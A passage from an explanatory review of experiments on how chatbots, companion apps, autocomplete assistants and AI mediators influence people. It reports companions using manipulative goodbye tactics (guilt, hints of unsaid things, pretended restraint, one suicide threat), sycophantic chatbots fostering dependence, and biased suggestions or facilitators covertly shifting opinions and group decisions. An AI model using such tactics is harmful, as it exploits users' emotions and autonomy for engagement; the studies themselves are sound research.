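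The country comparisons combine everyone in a country, including the third who never spoke to Gemini, so they don't rank how easily each country's people are manipulated. They may show only that Indian participants were more willing to sign or pay after reading anything. The policies also varied, with farm subsidies in India, public broadcasting in the US and private-school taxes in the UK. To find out whether Gemini had more influence in one country, researchers would have to compare the chatbot with the flip cards within each country and then compare those gaps. Still, the differences are large enough that a developer who tests a model only on Americans shouldn't assume the results hold in India.

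### What companions do when a user says goodbye

Companion apps offer a more direct test of manipulation in a relationship, because a user who says goodbye has made a decision that the company may want to reverse. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of the apps' replies to goodbyes and a series of experiments on the effects of those replies.

For the audit, the researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, said goodbye after four exchanges and classified the reply. On PolyBuzz and Talkie, more than half of the replies were manipulative. The share was 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced none. The average was 37% for the first five apps, or 31% with Flourish included. The gap between apps suggests that companies can choose to avoid the behaviour. Because the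 replies came after only four exchanges, a long relationship wasn't necessary for the apps to start making people feel bad about leaving.

The experiments involved more than 3,300 US adults. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

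| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
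| Pretending to hold the user back physically | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was the hint, in which the companion mentioned that it had one more thing to say. It produced the widely quoted rise of up to 14 times in the number of messages. That figure is so large because people who got a polite farewell wrote almost nothing more. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds. If it worked every evening for a year, the extra time would total about eight hours.

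Here too, how often a tactic was used did not match how well it worked. The apps most often told users that they were leaving too soon, which was one of the least effective tactics. They used the hint less than half as often.

Questionnaire answers suggested that curiosity made people stay after the hint, and that anger made them write more under all five tactics. Anger did not make them stay longer; perhaps they were telling the companion off before leaving. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt explained neither the longer stays nor the extra messages, although some of the replies seemed designed to cause it. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers asked about feelings only after the conversation was over.

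The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some reassured the companion that it had been good company. This is a fairly clear case of manipulation, since people stayed after they had decided to leave and got no more enjoyment from it.

Some of these tactics make users more inclined to leave. In a further experiment, people read one of the replies from an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the pretended restraint, 70 after the claim to need the user and 43 after the hint. So complaints and cancellations may discourage the most objectionable replies, but they would do little to discourage the hint, which was the most effective. De Freitas adds that curiosity did less to keep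 people chatting when they saw that the reply was meant to manipulate them.

### Real stakes, long relationships and vulnerable people

Participants in the experiments stood to lose only a pound, a few dollars or a minute and a half. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to find out whether a chatbot would, so they measured changes in belief and small commitments. We don't know which way the low stakes bias the results. People may resist harder when their savings or their marriage is at stake, or they may be more anxious and easier to influence.

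Most participants had also never used the chatbot before. Those in the basic-income experiment used theirs for three months, but as a general assistant. The participants who already trusted it moved more than the others (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), though this difference could be chance. In the goodbye experiments, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but this is little evidence of what happens after a year. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Guilt may have had no effect in the experiments because people don't feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they started using 15 minutes earlier.

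Interviews show some of what such short experiments miss. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. Companions claimed to need the user's care, begged for love and started sexual conversations that the user didn't want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker found participants through online forums and by contacting people who had written publicly about their companions, so we can't use the study to estimate how common such behaviour is. It also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much longer the pleas kept people in the relationship. But the suicide threat is a far stronger tactic than anything the experimenters tried, and the person who received it had much more reason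 to take it seriously than a participant in a short experiment would.

Vulnerable people are the hardest to study this way. None of these experiments recruited people because they were lonely, unwell or in crisis, and averages hide harm to a small minority, as they do in a company's trial of a new version. If a tactic led an extra 30% of the most vulnerable 2% into a bad decision and affected no one else, the overall share of people making bad decisions would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues had roughly 1,100 people per condition in each domain, and chance alone can produce a difference of 3 or 4 points between groups of that size. To find such an effect, researchers would have to deliberately recruit vulnerable people and expose them to a tactic suspected of harming them.

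## Experiments with writing assistants and AI mediators

Chatbots influence the people who talk to them, and writing assistants and AI mediators can also influence what people say to one another. The latter influence may be harder to notice because the words appear under the user's or the group's name.

### Autocomplete and opinions

In a 2023 experiment, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that was biased for or against it. Those who used the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph that matched its bias, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

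In March 2026, *Science Advances* published two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes three groups. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. The third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions.

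People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. This shift is about 12% of the scale's length, roughly the same as after a whole conversation of open argument in the basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues. The covert arguments in that experiment depended on the subject coming up, whereas people using autocomplete are already writing about it.

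The suggestions also shifted people's attitudes more than the list of arguments did. The team's preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their effect.

Suggestions may also influence people who reject them, but this is less certain. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci says more vaguely that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that these participants were included in the average. They also chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the unaided group to begin with.

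For the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some of them with biased suggestions from the newer GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when someone began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant added that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of participants who received biased suggestions again moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not.

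About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Team member Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot arguing openly was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. People can discount the other side's claims when they know they are in an argument, but a suggested phrase looks to them like a draft of their own thought.

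Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. But the experiments measured opinions right after the essay, and we don't know whether the shift would last until election day. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants months later, the effect of overt AI persuasion had mostly worn off. Williams-Ceci's team made the assistant biased on purpose, so their results show what a biased assistant can do, but not how biased the assistants in ordinary email programs are.

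### From composing to reacting

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how suggestions have this effect. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated assistant. Straight afterwards, they replayed each session, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

The process begins when the writer stops typing for a second or two, often while still working out what to say, and a suggestion appears. Reading it interrupts the writer's thinking. One interviewee complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

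Most interviewees kept suggested text that they agreed with, or at least didn't disagree with, and were more willing to accept it when it was fluent. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a suggestion, writers made it their own by changing a word or adding an example from their lives. Writers who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so they still wrote about a topic that the assistant had introduced.

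The logs fit this account. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical 250-second session. If the same tool had run while the control group was writing, its suggestions would have appeared for an estimated 72 seconds. Participants probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

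The essays also followed the assistant's choice of topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so we can attribute these differences to the assistant. A match between the suggestions a person saw and the topics of their essay is weaker evidence of its influence, because the model also bases its suggestions on what the person has already typed.

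Most interviewees felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Someone who sees only criticisms of social media, all of them true, may agree with each one and still write a lopsided essay. The warnings may have failed because telling people that an assistant is biased doesn't give them the arguments it left out.

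These writers did use their reason, but they mostly did not notice that the selection of ideas they were reasoning about was slanted. If a company had chosen the slant to win people over, that would count as manipulation under most of the philosophers' accounts, but a slant that came from the training data would do the writers the same harm.

The participants were writing short opinion pieces, not messages to people they knew. Still, Bhat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which suggestions made people's writing more positive and changed how they described themselves, and both effects could matter in private messages. For example, a man who is hurt that a friend forgot his birthday might accept the suggested reply "No worries at all!", and the friend would never learn that he minded.

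### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

The best-studied AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure, which takes a group of up to five people about 15 minutes per question:

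1. Each member writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32, from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how much that member would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
4. The system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings and shows the group the leading statements.
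5. The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and repeats the election. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election was the main reason people endorsed the statements so highly.

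The election uses the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Suppose three members prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two have the opposite order. A wins by beating both B and C three votes to two, even though two members rank it last and nobody ranks B last. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to the method because even a slight majority can override a minority. A rule based only on the least satisfied member would choose B, and members of the team had explored such a rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine.

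In the trials, minorities did better than this example suggests. The researchers compared the group statements with members' opinions using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, perhaps because people who disliked the first version had more to criticise. But this result is an average, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that minorities need a guarantee that holds in every group. An embedding also can't show whether a statement kept someone's objection or weakened it.

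Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts it at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

The discussions also left groups less divided than before. When the researchers repeated the trial with a representative sample of the UK population, the views of separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. People may have been persuaded by the better arguments, or the AI mediator's statements may have been biased. Tessler and colleagues report finding no link between bias in the statements and changes in belief. This is reassuring, but the evidence covers only small groups in one country.

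Some critics question whether AI mediators should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the argument of one critic, Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not treat consensus as the purpose of deliberation. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may work against people reasoning together.

The members of a group also never speak to each other directly. This makes it easier to be frank, but it may do little to build trust or empathy. For example, two flatmates could both approve a fair statement about the cleaning and still resent each other as much as before.

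### Facilitators in live discussions

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put AI facilitators into live group chats. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 in donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members privately split a budget among three of the charities, chatted for five minutes and then split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout.

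In the larger experiment, each of 225 groups had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised and one with a facilitator that followed a set of principles. The last one stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons. Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion.

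But the facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Each round split the money three ways, so the average share was 33%, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often restated the splits members had proposed, so an unusual proposal could gain weight through repetition. This is plausible but doesn't fully fit, since the summarising facilitator restated more and had the smaller effect. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances of finding a fluke. But a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the shift is probably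 real even if its cause is uncertain.

The participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. They liked the recaps and questions, and many said the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. Yet the gap between talkative and quiet members hardly changed, and groups sent 14 messages per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Message counts alone wouldn't justify the phrase, because a person can get a better hearing without sending more messages, but the study's survey measures of equal participation didn't improve either.

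*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse. Its AI facilitator did draw in quieter members, but people in those groups felt no more able to contribute than people in other groups. The researchers had 281 groups of five choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each member knew only some of the 30 facts about the cities. All the facts together favoured Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria, so a group could discover the better choice only by pooling what its members knew.

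Some groups had no help, some saw an opening message urging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o. The last column of the table shows how many groups would have chosen Eldoron if they had decided by adding up the good and bad points they mentioned.

| Help given | Every member added a new fact | Chose Eldoron | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron |
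|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Opening message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups with no help. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The differences in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that the extra facts led to better decisions. The extra facts seldom changed which city the evidence favoured. Many groups whose facts favoured Eldoron still chose another city, probably because every member had initially preferred Myloria.

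Members rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for a human facilitator. Some members liked being prompted to speak, while one felt pressured and singled out.

### AI agents as ordinary members of a group

An AI system can also influence a group without any special role in it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 players, some of them AI agents that all ran on the same language model. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired the players at random, and both players in a pair described the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, such a group tends to settle on shared wording. The researchers measured how similar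 in meaning the final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 meant identical texts.

| AI agents among 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

Three agents seemed to help the humans agree, mostly by moving towards human wording. With eight or twelve agents, the humans and agents favoured different wording, and agreement fell. With eighteen, agreement recovered, but the groups now used the agents' wording, with words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" where people had used words like "rabbit" and "sit". The humans were less happy with these descriptions, even though they had converged on them.

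The agents influenced people because they resembled one another, although no one had told them to persuade anybody. Copies of one model began with similar descriptions and changed them less from round to round than people did, so they acted like a group that had agreed in advance. People were at first less willing to adopt wording from a partner they thought was an AI, but this resistance disappeared where agents were a large majority.

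The exact thresholds are not very reliable. The three-agent condition seems to have included only one group, so some of the differences in the table may come from the particular people involved. The drop in agreement at eight agents disappeared with a weaker model. The players also had no stake in how they described a shape, whereas friends arguing about money or politics might hold out longer.

A similar effect could still arise in a group chat with no AI members. If most of the friends in it accept suggestions from the same writing assistant, their messages will start out alike for the same reason the agents' descriptions did.

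### Why satisfaction is a poor safeguard

The best argument for AI mediators is that most groups would otherwise have no mediator at all. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, more than a family or a residents' association can afford. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the same case for politics. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, while AI could summarise and moderate discussions among thousands at little extra cost per person. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages.

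The experiments partly support this case. The Habermas Machine saved time and helped people find common ground, and GPT-4o drew in members who might otherwise have said nothing. Neither facilitation experiment showed that groups reached better decisions, but a quick, fair summary would be useful enough for many groups.

Scale also makes steering more serious. Human facilitators steer discussions too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out across many groups. If one model facilitates thousands of groups, the same bias could recur in all of them. A shift of 5.5 percentage points hardly matters when three people divide a small sum, but it would matter a great deal to a charity that lost that much in every discussion.

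People in the group can't easily notice a facilitator's influence, because they see only one version of their discussion and don't know how they would have divided the money without the facilitator. They can judge whether it was polite, clear and attentive. In the smaller charity experiment, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku, although those two models wrote more than twice as much and participants wrote slightly less with them. Parisi and colleagues also report that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators changed how the money was divided.

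Ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a mediator and a worse way to train one. Enríquez and colleagues point out that users may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. A facilitator trained on participants' approval would do more of what people enjoy, just as training on approval can make a chatbot flatter its users. Steering that nobody notices would not lower the facilitator's ratings.

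Dissatisfaction is informative. People complained when facilitators interrupted too often, and the players who ended up with the agents' geometric descriptions said they liked them less. But disliking the descriptions did not stop those players from adopting them.

To detect steering, a developer has to compare the decisions of groups that used the mediator with those of similar groups that did not. Members could catch some errors themselves if, as Tessler and colleagues propose, they could see and correct the preferences that the Habermas Machine predicts for them. For example, a woman who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote could object if she saw that the system had counted her in favour.

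## Experiments on dependence, from one conversation to four weeks

Dependence takes time to develop, so an experiment with a single conversation can show only how it might begin. Most of the longer trials last two to four weeks, which is long enough for a chatbot to stop being a novelty but much shorter than the months or years some people spend with an AI companion.

### One conversation about a quarrel

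In their research on people's preference for flattering answers, Cheng and colleagues also tested how those answers affect a quarrel. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, other members had decided that the poster had. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had adapted the chatbot to side with some participants and express disapproval to the others.

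Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower each average rating was after sycophantic replies.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
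| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live conversations, which were the closest to ordinary use, had the smallest effect, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

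Neither the tone nor the label changed how much a reply influenced people, though they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being told you're wrong. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The lack of a neutral condition matters less for ordinary use, where a user who gets flattery also misses out on criticism.

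In the live experiment, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They also liked it more, so their wish to return after one pleasant conversation is not dependence in the sense used here, although the paper's title says that sycophancy "promotes dependence".

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and included a neutral chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

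By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between these two ratings was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

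A fifth of a point is a small difference, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. But the result fits one of their shorter experiments, in which 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. After a sycophantic conversation, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations more than after a neutral one) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26). A woman whose chatbot has just told her that her anger at her sister makes perfect sense may see less point in calling a friend, who might ask what the sister said.

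One possible explanation is that the chatbot turned people against those they were quarrelling with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on another 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect on quarrels in the *Science* experiments came from the criticism in the comparison group, although the two teams measured different things.

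People seem to want this kind of chatbot. When 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

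MIT and OpenAI jointly ran one of the first long trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

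*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team registered its questions and four outcomes in advance: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Each participant received $100.

Neither assignment had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Early accounts of the trial gave a different impression because the first abstract included a claim that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, at least among lighter users. The current abstract no longer includes it.

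Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, this result doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on loneliness. If all nine combinations of voice and topic had made people slightly lonelier, comparing them would not have revealed it. Participants were on average a little less lonely at the end than at the start, but without a group that used no chatbot, we can't tell why.

In the trial's best-known finding, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. They adjusted for how people felt at the start, but that does not account for what happened during the month. For example, a breakup in the second week could lead someone both to talk to the chatbot every night and to be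 lonely at the end of the fourth week.

A longer study suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each lead to the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection. Because the results depend on the measure, they are weak evidence about which comes first.

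Fang and colleagues also found that women were socialising less than men after four weeks, adjusting for how much participants socialised at the start. Participants whose chatbot spoke in a voice of the opposite gender ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than those whose chatbot's voice matched their own gender. These analyses were exploratory and covered many personal traits, some of which would appear to matter by chance. The difference in socialising could also be unrelated to the chatbot, as men's and women's social lives may have changed differently over the four weeks without it.

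### A measured dose of relationship-seeking

To find out whether a behaviour causes dependence, researchers need to vary it and keep the rest of the chatbot the same. Kirk and colleagues did this with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces a word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the model towards a trait.

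Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a colder one. They adjusted it until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, replaced its own numbers *h* at that layer with

*h* + λ*v*,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, describes feelings and experiences it has supposedly had, and shows a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is formal and impersonal. The trial used these three doses and the two halfway between them.

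Written instructions could have produced similar characters, but users can persuade a chatbot to depart from its instructions. In a test where simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner, those that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

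In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the other half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points higher for engagement than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the warm versions and rose by about the same amount for the cold ones. People found the two equally helpful throughout.

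Wanting, by contrast, increased. Participants' weekly ratings of sadness that the conversations were over averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster at higher doses. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to look for AI companionship in future.

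Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. This makes the rise weaker evidence of growing craving, since people often feel sad when something ends, even if they had begun to tire of it. The approaching end doesn't explain why sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, because everyone's trial ended at the same point, but that difference in pace was only just statistically significant.

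Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at the strongest dose, λ = 1. At that dose the chatbot seems to have put some people off, perhaps because claims of human experience sound odd coming from a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model behaved like their own model at λ = 0.28. Models were becoming more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. If developers continued in that direction, their models would move towards the peak.

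The chatbot's memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. One reason may be that a warm chatbot seems to remember people even when it doesn't. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated its memory 13 points higher.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the month of chatbot use. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but the effect faded over the weeks. The relationship-seeking and colder groups had about the same scores at the end on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. The groups also did not differ significantly in loneliness or social connection.

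The choice of subject mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed their emotions every day had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who debated policy. Compared with people in the separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. If that non-randomised comparison is sound, talking about feelings did no direct harm, but people missed the small benefit they would have gained from debating policy.

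### The number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also worked out, for each participant, whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The last row is the pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. To show how much a chatbot's behaviour adds to it, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

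number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, about one extra person showed the pattern, or about 4.3 per 100. This does not mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent, because many people showed the pattern with a colder chatbot too. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies shares of roughly 25% with a relationship-seeking chatbot and 21% with a colder one.

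Among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, the share was roughly 27%, compared with roughly 18% among people who talked about policy with a colder chatbot. That is about 9.1 extra people per 100, or one extra person for every 11. The first group's conditions are the closest to how people use an AI companion.

The figures are less precise than they look because Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and so reach statistical significance more easily. The usual 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published results, are about 0 to 9 extra people per 100 for the first comparison and about 3 to 15 for the second, so the first result is borderline and the second is fairly solid.

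"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. In medicine, the number needed to harm usually refers to something a patient would notice, such as a stroke. Here, the classification depends on the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking falls from 80 to 78 while sadness rises from 30 to 32 counts as showing signs of dependence. People classified this way may not have neglected friends or work. The relationship-seeking versions also began with higher ratings, so they had further to fall, and even at the end people found them more engaging than the colder ones.

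The figure also doesn't show what would happen to someone who gave up chatbots, since everyone in both groups had one. It is most useful to a developer deciding how warm to make a product.

### Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness

Wanting more of a chatbot would be reasonable if it made people much less lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found some short-term relief. According to Knowledge at Wharton, talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none.

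The team also had people talk to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes the result as temporary relief. People got relief from each conversation, but it did not build up over the week. A chatbot may therefore offer worthwhile relief without treating the cause.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether two weeks of conversation would leave people less lonely overall. For the trial, at the University of British Columbia, they recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many are lonely. Some texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.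 Both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

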